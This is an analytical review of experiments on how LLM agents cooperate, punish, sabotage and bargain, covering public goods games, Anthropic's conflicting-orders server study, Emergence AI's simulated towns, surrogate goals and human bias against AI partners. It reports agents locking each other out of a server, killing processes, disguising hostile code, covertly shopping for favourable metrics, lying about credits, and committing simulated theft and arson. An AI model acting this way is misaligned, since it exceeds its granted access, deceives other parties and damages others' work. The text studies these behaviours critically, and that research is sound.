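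An agent gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it. If the others together assign it more than 0.2 punishment points for each token it keeps, it loses more than it gained and does better by contributing. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the agents' games, punishment lowered them at every model size.

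The slopes in the table describe who received the punishment. A positive slope means that agents who contributed more also received more punishment.

| Model size, billions of parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
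| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The contrast with people is smaller than it looks, because the agents already contributed far more than 3 tokens without punishment. The 7-billion-parameter model's contribution could have risen by at most 4.4 tokens before reaching the maximum of 20, but this limit can't explain why contributions fell.

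The prompts may explain why punishment failed to deter. Teo describes the printed prompts as exact copies of what the agents received, and none of the contribution prompts mentions that the others will be able to punish. People in the human experiments knew this before they contributed. If the printed prompts are complete, an agent could only have noticed punishment as an unexplained drop in its past earnings, which would give it little reason to contribute more. The experiment would then show little about how agents respond to a threat of punishment.

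Economists use the term "antisocial punishment" for punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Teo cites a 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter that found its frequency varied between human societies. Such punishment removes the incentive to contribute, and can reverse it if high contributors lose the most. Three of the Qwen models showed this pattern over the whole game, while the largest mostly punished low contributors. Teo treats the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication, because the slopes also changed a lot with the wording of the prompt.

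### Retaliation and wording

People who punish high contributors are often retaliating, because high contributors are the most likely to have punished them earlier. To test whether agents also retaliate, Teo measured the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. It stayed between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size, which Teo takes as evidence against retaliation.

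This test is weak because the printed punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions, so an agent deciding whom to punish has no record of having been punished. Round-one results are better evidence because there is nothing yet to retaliate against. In that round, the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already punished high contributors more than low contributors. The 7-billion-parameter model did the opposite in round one and developed the antisocial pattern later, so Teo's description of the pattern as an immediate reflex fits only two of the three models.

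Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" had lowered contributions. Four versions of the prompt described the same action as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or an assignment of points. The main results come from the "deduction" version. Contributions didn't fall consistently as the word became harsher, and Teo concludes that the sanctions lowered contributions because of their cost, not their name.

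The wording results only weakly support this conclusion. Final contributions by the 14-billion-parameter model ranged from 5.92 tokens with "points" to 10.70 with "punishment", a gap more than twice the 2.18-token drop that Teo attributes to sanctions. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than it did without sanctions. Differences this large between labels suggest that either the labels affected how much agents deducted or the results are noisy. Teo doesn't report margins of error for these results.

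### Is punishing the generous spite?

A sample prompt in Teo's paper shows why neither spite nor envy explains this pattern well. The agent has contributed 10 tokens, A 14, B 8 and C 11. The pot pays everyone 17.2 tokens, so the agent has 27.2, A has 23.2, B has 29.2 and C has 26.2. An agent that dislikes being behind or wants to finish first would punish B, the only member who has more than it does. An agent that values every member's losses equally would have no reason to single out A, and would punish everybody or nobody, depending on whether s is above 1/3.

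The model may single out A, who is already the poorest, because it specifically aims to hurt generous members, or it may be making a simpler mistake. The prompt lists a number beside each member and asks for another. A small model that partly copied the contributions into its answer would punish the highest contributors most without aiming to. Listing the tokens each member kept, instead of the contributions, would be a good test, because copying would then lead the model to punish low contributors.

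Other results in the same study also suggest poor understanding. The smaller models contributed more when told the game was a competition than when told the players were team-mates, while larger models did the opposite. Teo's program also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded. Because these are small models from 2024, tested in a single-author draft, error seems a better explanation than spite, and the results are weak evidence about current agents either way.

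### Choosing a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2006 experiment on people by Gürerk and colleagues, and lets agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joins either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free one, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and shares them equally among that group's members.

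Members of the sanctioning group then receive another 20 tokens. They can spend 1 token to give another member 1, or spend 1 to take 3 away, and they keep whatever they don't spend. The agents' identifying numbers change every round, so no agent can build a reputation or retaliate against a particular partner in later rounds. The prompts don't give the agents a goal, though an agent's history can include its rank by earnings.

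The amount of punishment can be estimated from the payoffs. Agents in either group have 40 tokens a round to begin with, because those in the sanction-free group also receive the second 20. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the combined total. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment point destroys 4, counting the punisher's cost. If c is the average contribution and p is the average number of punishment points each agent assigns, the average payoff is

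40 + 0.6c − 4p.

The last column of the table gives the value of 4p from this formula. These estimates are rough because the paper's per-round and cumulative payoffs don't match exactly for some models. They also rely on the assumption that every sanction reached another agent.

| Model | Joined sanctioning group | Average contribution | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Tokens destroyed per agent per round |
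|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 4 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 3 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 2 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 11 |

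People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens, and almost 93% had joined the sanctioning group by the end. They used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the most cooperative models contribute about as much as people by rewarding each other.

Rewards were more common than punishments, but a low ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't always mean that agents rarely punished. Llama's ratio was only 0.06 because its agents gave so many rewards, about 18 tokens each per round by the same rough calculation. They also assigned about one punishment point each per round, slightly more than the o1-mini agents did. GPT-4o was the only model that hardly punished at all.

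Llama's agents don't seem to have kept contributing out of fear of punishment. When the researchers reduced the effect of a punishment point from 3 tokens to 1, the agents' average contribution stayed at 18.8. When the researchers raised the cost of a point from 1 token to 3, the average was 18.5. Neither change had a noticeable effect, though each figure comes from a single run.

### More reasoning and more punishment

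The paper's title refers to its finding that reasoning models cooperated less than the others. The clearest support comes from o1-mini. One o1-mini agent in a group without sanctions explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The model's agents often avoided the group with sanctions, and some said they chose a group to avoid risk or complexity.

The results for o3-mini complicate this conclusion. Its three rows compare one model at different levels of reasoning effort, which is fairer than comparing different models. As effort increased, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but average payoffs fell from 43.7 to 37.0. At high effort, the agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens with the same contributions and no punishment, and 40 if they had all contributed nothing and never sanctioned anyone, so punishment wiped out the whole gain from contributing.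 The high-effort figures come from one run, as do those for o1-preview, so the trend needs replication.

Heavy punishment may be an attempt to discipline free-riders rather than spite, since nearly a third of the high-effort agents' contributions were 5 tokens or less. Such discipline can be worthwhile over 15 rounds if the free-riders respond by contributing more. A group can also over-punish by accident, because members choose their sanctions without knowing what the others will do. If six agents each assign 3 points to the same free-rider, they spend 18 tokens and destroy 54, far more than the 20 it could have kept.

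The agents' stated reasons are limited evidence of their motives. GPT-4o sorted these reasons into 15 categories. It found an appeal to cooperation in 85% of the most cooperative models' explanations for sanctions, and a moral consideration in 35%. No category covers a wish to harm another agent or finish ahead of it, so GPT-4o would have put a spiteful explanation under emotions, payoff maximisation or "other".

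An inexpensive direct test would give two agents 10 points each and the single decision described at the start, with neutral labels, no grievance and no instruction to maximise anything. In one control, paying 1 point would have no effect on the other agent, and in another, it would give the other agent 5 points. An agent that paid equally often in all three versions would probably have misread the rules or favoured one of the options. If it paid mainly when this reduced the other agent's points, researchers could raise the price until it stopped, to estimate s. Repeating the test with a rival's label on the other agent would show whether the favouritism in Chen's experiments can become a willingness to do harm.

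## Three agents with conflicting orders on one server

Agents can also destroy one another's work because their tasks conflict, not out of spite. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes an experiment that gave three agents reasonable orders that contradicted one another.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave three copies of one model four hours to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server. Each copy had to use a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 of these episodes with each model, after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments.

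### How the conflicts developed

When the agents got in each other's way, every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others' work increasingly aggressively. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

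- Force: one agent locked the others out of the server.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the agents were still in conflict after four hours.

Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. Many of these agents left written apologies in the project's files, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. The fighting also ends when agents become passive, but then whichever agent was least willing to stop controls the server.

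### Which models settled

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 episodes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview also settled most of theirs, usually within two hours. Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or never ended. The software vendor Hyrax puts the share that ended by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6, but these figures are less certain because they don't appear in the text of Anthropic's report.

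In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The 98% figure counts such episodes as truces regardless of any earlier damage, so it doesn't measure whether the agents behaved well throughout.

Anthropic's conclusion that a model's willingness to settle is independent of its other capabilities seems too strong, because the oldest models settled least and Mythos 5 reached a truce almost every time. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a more capable model may still attack first, and can do so faster.

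A simple calculation shows why skill might make force more attractive. Suppose completing its own order is worth V to an agent. It can accept a fair draw among the three, or fight at a cost of c and win with probability w. Fighting is better when

wV − c > V/3,

or w > 1/3 + c/V. Evenly matched agents each win a third of the time, so all three should prefer the draw. But if a fight costs a tenth of V, an agent needs only a little over a 43% chance of winning to prefer fighting. An agent that can lock the others out before they react has a much better chance than that.

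By the same reasoning, an agent that has already locked out its rivals has no selfish reason to let them back in. The Mythos agents that let rivals back in seem to have given weight to something besides their own order, perhaps the other users' orders or the harm the agents had caused.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test how well the program performed in each language and keep the winning version. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their orders. They kept the agreement although no code enforced it, whereas agents in the contract experiments often broke such agreements. Their owners might still object, because the agents settled a question that people should arguably have decided.

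### How this differs from a one-shot game

The agents had no shared history, as in a one-shot game. But they had four hours to retaliate, apologise and change course, so direct reciprocity was possible. They also had to discover that they had counterparties, whereas a prisoner's dilemma prompt lists the players, moves and payoffs.

Lockouts weaken the incentive to cooperate that repetition usually creates. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects can't stop its partner from defecting in the next round. An agent on the server could lock out its rivals so that they couldn't respond, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an agent that expects to prevent it. Lockouts were possible partly because the set-up gave the agents administrator rights. An operator could remove the advantage of striking first by restricting those rights, without changing the model.

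The destruction also served an assigned task, unlike paying to burn a stranger's money. An agent attacking only to finish its task should stop once the others stop interfering, while a spiteful agent would continue. The truces, and the agents that cleaned up after themselves, fit task completion better than spite.

### Why the agents attacked

The agents may have misread one another's intentions. Defending the server would be reasonable if an intruder really were wrecking it. Agents also called truces once they understood the conflict, which supports this explanation. But misunderstanding can't explain everything, because one Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access while noting that this could harm "real colleagues".

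Another possibility is that the agents took their orders too literally. An order to rewrite a program doesn't cover what to do if someone else is rewriting it too. A sensible contractor would stop and ask, but according to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating in the name of their orders. CoopEval's instruction to maximise points may have had a similar effect.

The agents also had poor ways to communicate. They used text files and the notes attached to code changes, whereas Anthropic gave agents a shared forum in its other software experiments.

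Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could tell each agent at the start that two others have valid but conflicting orders. If most of the sabotage stopped, the likely cause would be that the agents had misread each other's intent. If fully informed agents kept fighting until their orders also told them to stop and ask about conflicts, literal obedience would be the more likely cause. Giving the agents a forum would test the effect of communication. Testing every combination of these three changes would require eight conditions. With 120 episodes in each, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect large effects.

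Another useful test would replace the rivals with a faulty program that keeps undoing the agent's changes. A model that treated the fault as a deliberate attack would have a general tendency to see hostility where there is none.

### Copies that defect together

Being able to talk may not be enough for agents to cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication allowed. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The report gives no payoffs, number of rounds or number of games, so this is an anecdote rather than a measured rate.

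Anthropic presents the result as an example of conformity, because agents running on the same model often make the same choice. In one project, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. Conformity explains why the players all made the same choice, but not why they chose to defect, since copies that expect to match each other have a reason to cooperate. Perhaps every copy defected when it thought it had reached the last round, but this is a guess.

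Similar agents can also harm one another even when their goals don't conflict. When agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, each was only trying to get its own work done, but together they flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Two weeks in a simulated town

The start-up Emergence AI has run agents together for much longer. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents into each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents could talk, send messages, write laws and vote. They constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which they could either steal or earn by winning their neighbours' votes for a grant.

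The table shows the number of crimes in each town, according to Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. It counts punches, thefts and arsons that succeeded.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged roughly 4.6 crimes a day for each of the ten original agents. Grok's total is much lower because its town lasted only about four days. GPT-5-mini's two crimes aren't evidence of cooperation, because its agents failed to do what they needed to survive and all died within seven days.

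The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases in that town of an agent falsely claiming to have run out, usually while asking others for help. The other towns had between zero and seven such cases. These agents got credits from others by lying, which a count of punches, thefts and arsons does not include.

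### Did the prompts invite violence?

The town's rules banned violence, theft and arson, but other parts of the prompt encouraged conflict. Agents had a need called influence, and the prompt listed punching among the ways to restore it, before adding that violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. According to its description, the arson tool was only for agents whose character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included tools like this to create moral dilemmas, so an agent that set fires may have been playing the role it thought it had been given.

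All the single-model towns used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the differences between them. But the number of runs limits what the comparison shows. The company ran each set-up several times and reports one representative run for each. It says the broad outcomes were consistent across runs, though the exact numbers varied, and it makes no causal claims about the models.

The published counts are also inconsistent. For the mixed town, the company's account gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 (158 acts of violence, 55 arsons and 24 thefts). That breakdown lists 28 arsons by Flora, an agent running on Gemini, but a narrative in the same paper gives 56. The counts are reliable enough to distinguish hundreds of crimes from none, but not for finer comparisons.

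### Learning bad norms or hitting back

Emergence AI argues that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. The evidence is three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade, who threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home and the library twice. Kade's crimes look much more like retaliation against one neighbour than the adoption of a new norm.

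Grok's agents changed more, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained them. That is possible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who filled just three of its ten roles. In the Grok town, the agents could also retaliate against one another, and they first exchanged punches within hours of the start.

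The mixed town's crime count eventually levelled off when seven of its ten agents died, according to the company's account. The paper also suggests that the town may have developed some restraint. But two Gemini agents had committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown, so losing one or two agents could have changed the total a great deal.

### The same model in both experiments

Sonnet 4.6 behaved very differently in the two companies' experiments. Ten copies spent 15 days in the town without a recorded crime, but when three copies had conflicting orders on one server, the conflict usually ended by force or was never settled. The town had explicit laws, and its tools for harming others carried warnings that using them was criminal. On the server, locking out another user is an ordinary administrative action, and each agent's order gave it a reason to do so. A model's behavior in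 one setting may therefore be weak evidence of what it does when its task conflicts with someone else's.

The towns also provide some evidence against a lack of communication as a general explanation. Their agents could talk at any time and met repeatedly, but the Gemini town still had 683 crimes. A forum might still help agents whose main problem is not knowing why their work keeps disappearing.

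### The second set of towns

Emergence AI released the results of a second experiment on 15 September 2026. The experiment ran for 16 days and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight towns of ten agents, seven with a single model and one mixed. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, also counts eight towns, but Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven.

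This time the researchers disrupted the towns with phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley reports that in one case, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Like the agents on Anthropic's server, they acted on a mistaken belief, but here it came from other agents. The Grok town died out on the fourth day, as in May. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Нова притеснителна симулация* that the town's agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

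Barkley reports lying and theft but no crime counts, so it is unclear whether the newer models were more or less destructive than those in May. Even with counts, the comparison would be difficult because the company changed the models and added the disruptions at the same time. Running the new models several times each in towns without the disruptions would separate the two effects.

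## Bargaining with a counterparty met once

The agents on Anthropic's server sabotaged one another without demanding anything. In a negotiation, a stranger may instead threaten to destroy something unless it gets its way, and an agent bargaining for a person needs a good response to that threat. The stranger may also be a person who treats the agent worse because it is a machine.

### Why a threat to destroy can pay

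In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. His rival Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative ads about his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose also that Alice gains $300 if Bob leaves, leaving costs Bob $300, and the ads would cost him $500.

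If Bob's agent gives in with probability p, and Alice always carries out the threat when it refuses, she expects

300p − 100(1 − p) = 400p − 100.

Alice profits on average from making the threat whenever p, the probability that the agent gives in, is above 1/4. She spends the $100 only if the threat fails, so she can profit even if the agent usually refuses.

If the agent gives in, $300 moves from Bob to Alice. If it refuses and Alice runs the ads, she and Bob lose a combined $600 and Bob is still in the market. In that case, both would have been better off if she had never made the threat.

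Once Bob's agent has refused, running the ads can't change its answer. If Alice will never deal with Bob again and nobody else will hear about it, a selfish Alice keeps her $100, so the threat was a bluff. But Bob's agent can't count on that, because Alice may be angry enough to go through with it, or she may have an AI agent with orders to carry out every threat it makes. If Bob's agent thinks the ads will run with probability c if it refuses, refusing costs Bob $500c on average, and giving in is cheaper when c is above 0.6.

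Meeting only once makes a bluff more likely, but it also removes some of the usual restraints on threats, because Alice has no future business with Bob to lose. If she expected later deals with him to earn her more than the threat would, and he refused to deal with anyone who threatened him, she would not threaten him.

Bob also has less reason to resist. Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ, giving in always brings the same demand in the next round, and a single refusal ends the demands for good. Bob then loses 300/(1 − δ) in total if he keeps giving in, and at most 500, if Alice runs the ads, when he refuses. He loses less by refusing when δ is above 0.4. In a single meeting he has no later demands to deter, so he loses less by giving in to a serious threat. A public record of who makes threats and who gives in to them could restore both restraints, but only if later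 partners read it.

### A harmless substitute

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent to draw threats away from what he cares about. Tobias Baumann described the idea in a 2017 essay. In this example, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on ads. Alice can then threaten to burn $100, and the agent gives in just as often as it would to the threat of ads, which the table assumes is 70% of the time.

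| | Alice threatens to run ads | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in (70%)** | Alice +300, Bob −300 | Alice +300, Bob −300 |
| **Agent refuses (30%)** | Alice −100, Bob −500 | Alice −100, Bob 0 |
| **Average** | Alice +180, Bob −360 | Alice +180, Bob −210 |

The substitute saves Bob $150 on average by removing the damage from threats that fail, and it costs Alice nothing. It doesn't protect Bob from extortion, since he still loses $300 whenever his agent gives in.

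Bob doesn't need to know the 70% figure, because the substitute helps him at any rate below 100%. If he instead paid Alice in advance to leave him alone, he would have to guess the right price. He could also commit his agent to refuse every threat, but then he loses $500 each time someone runs the ads anyway.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that in this basic version Alice earns $180 from either threat, so she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, burning money. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the ads threat. If the agent gave in only 68% of the time, that threat would earn Alice $172, and she would switch to burning money. If she threatened to run ads anyway, Bob's average loss would rise from $360 to $364, which seems a small price.

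Credibility is a harder problem, especially between strangers. Alice has to believe that the agent really minds if she burns her money, which sounds like a bluff. If she thinks the agent would give in to that threat only 40% of the time, she expects $60 from it and will threaten to run ads instead. She could test the agent over a long relationship, but in a single meeting Bob would need some other proof, such as letting her inspect the agent's code.

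The substitute could also attract new threats. Almost anyone can burn $100, including people who could never have harmed Bob's business. If his agent treats every burned $100 as a $500 loss, they can all extort him. The agent therefore has to check whether the other side could have made a real threat at the same cost, counting legal risk. A rival who might be sued for spreading false rumours would find burning money cheaper and might threaten more often.

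### Four ways to build it into a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money the same way as a threat to harm the target. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a restaurant owner refuses to buy a listing from a fraudulent business directory. The company threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the amount of money that spreading them would cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model can only give in or refuse.

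They compared four methods:

- Prompting: the model's instructions explain surrogate goals and tell it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threat.
- Three steps: the model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a separate call to the model rewrites the scenario with the ordinary threat, and a third call responds to the rewritten version.
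- Three steps with a trained translator: the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step methods use separate calls so that the model making the decision never receives the original threat. If that model were told that Alice would only burn her own money, it might reasonably refuse more often, and the substitute would stop working. If the detection and rewriting are perfect, the response must match the ordinary one.

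The main test compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before any changes with how often it gave in to the money-burning threat afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues squared each scenario's difference and averaged the results, so that giving in too often in one scenario couldn't cancel out refusing too often in another. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

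Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, and the three-step method did nearly as well. Prompting was much worse on every model and also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which it was supposed to leave unchanged. The three-step method often failed on GPT-3.5, which frequently refused to rewrite threats and produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

### Side effects

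An agent that is averse to burning money might also start protecting money when there is no threat. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. They tested for this in 1,216 further scenarios where the model could prevent money from burning and nobody made a threat. By a rough conversion of their scores, the three-step method changed the models' choices by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning, the most accurate method for threats, changed them by about 9 points.

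Prompting also had less predictable side effects. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 scored about as well as before, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The other methods had little or no effect on ability.

In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pizzas, as readily as to real ones, and some models never gave in to any threat. Oesterheld and colleagues had to rewrite the basic prompt to get varied responses to real threats and fewer surrenders to pointless ones. For a negotiating agent, giving in to pointless threats is a bigger problem than the choice between ads and burned money.

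The experiments use old models (the fine-tuning dates from April 2024), and current models may handle the instructions better. More importantly, nobody played Alice, so the results show that a model can respond to both threats in about the same way, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one. Real targets also have more than two options. Bob could answer negative ads with positive ads of his own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be. A useful next experiment would let a second agent choose which threat to make and measure how much damage Bob suffers.

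### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Surrogate goals deal with a counterparty that seeks gain and would use the same tactics on anyone. People may also treat an AI agent differently because it is an AI.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, had people play prisoner's dilemmas with either a human or an artificial agent acting on a human's behalf. In one-shot games, people cooperated as often with artificial agents as with humans. When the same pair played a fixed number of rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with an artificial agent than with a human.

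Participants also said what they expected their partner to do. A player who expects defection may defect in self-defence, but defecting against a partner expected to cooperate is exploitation. Participants who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a person, even though the agent represented somebody.

The one-shot result is reassuring for agents that meet people only once, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference in how people treat the two kinds of partner. Even an experiment with 200 people per kind of partner, each making one choice, could have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on that difference. Deroy and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether the cooperation people show in anonymous one-shot encounters extends to AI. Across their nine experiments, people did cooperate less with AI than with other people, and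 mistrust didn't explain the difference.

### Why being nice to people wasn't enough

Researchers call this gap the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether an agent's persona could close it. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. A cooperative agent considered both players' points, a selfish agent considered only its own, and a fair agent considered both but gave priority to its own. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to their partner.

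Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Defecting against a cooperator therefore raised a player's score by only 10 points and lowered the partner's by 60.

Participants who knew whether their partners were machines cooperated about as often with fair agents as with humans. They cooperated less with cooperative agents than with humans, by 0.52 standard deviations, even though those agents consistently kept their promises and participants rated them as more trustworthy than humans. They cooperated least with selfish agents, 0.97 standard deviations less than with humans.

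Selfish calculation doesn't explain this pattern. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defecting gains a player

10q + 30(1 − q) = 30 − 20q.

The gain from defecting is smallest, at 10 points, against a partner that always cooperates. Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, so defecting against them should have been slightly more tempting. People seem instead to have regarded cooperation with fair agents as the norm. When asked to guess how often other participants had cooperated, they gave higher estimates for games with fair agents than with humans.

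Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises, and they suggest that people respond well to a partner who won't tolerate exploitation. That may be right, but the curve combines three personas that also differed in how they wrote and played. A better test would keep the persona fixed and vary only the broken promises. The current evidence doesn't give an owner good reason to make an agent less honest.

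Participants never met the same agent twice, but every agent they met had the same persona, so the design also isn't quite a series of single encounters. After a few rounds, a participant facing cooperative agents could work out that the next one would probably cooperate and that none would retaliate. People dealing with many copies of one commercial agent are in a similar position, and if that agent is generous to every stranger, they may learn to exploit the next copy.

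In the other half of the study, participants knew only that their partners might be machines or humans. The main pattern was the same, but the gap for cooperative agents shrank to 0.19 standard deviations. Knowing for certain that a partner was a machine may have made it easier for participants to exploit it, though hiding that fact would raise concerns about honesty.

### The price of an AI label

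AI agents write and bargain differently from people, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to an agent's conduct or to the fact that it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, removed the difference in conduct by having humans make every decision and labelling some of those humans "AI".

The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave out the third, or all three could agree. The points lost value every second. Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels, and participants saw the other two players' labels but not their own.

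In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. They joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, and received an average of £0.873 from each agreement they joined, compared with £0.996. Exclusion explains a little under a third of the gap and worse terms explain the rest, so a platform that only checked whether agents were getting deals would miss most of the disadvantage.

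The bias already appeared in the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.33 points on average and the AI 2.39. Players labelled AI without knowing it made similar offers, averaging 3.23 to the human and 2.58 to the AI.

Godazgar and colleagues told half of the groups that the AI was an independent agent and the other half that it was a delegate acting for a human. They expected people to treat delegates better, since a person would bear the loss. The gap was £0.160 for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates, so the description made little difference, though the data can't quite rule out a small effect.

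It is less clear that people gained by exploiting AI-labelled players. In two-player deals, people kept 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have offered AI players less at first and then had to raise the offer to get a deal, but the study doesn't establish this.

The participants were Americans recruited online, and about 9% later said they had doubted that the AI players were real. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, so this wasn't a one-shot experiment. But the gap showed no clear trend over the rounds, so people probably didn't need several rounds to start treating players labeled as AI differently. Humans played every role, so the result can't show how people would treat an agent that actually bargained like a machine.

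### Suspicion of people who use AI

A person may also be worse off for using AI, or for seeming likely to use it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran a one-shot public goods game with people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Each member of a four-person group had 20 tokens, and every token put in the common pool paid 0.4 to each member. The main comparison involved 161 people who couldn't use AI themselves. Half of them knew that nobody in their group could, while the others knew that some members might.

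Contributions averaged 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it. That is a fall of 22%, although Atella-Suri and Kube report 29%, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure. The evidence for the fall is fairly weak, because the p-value of .042 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about .08.

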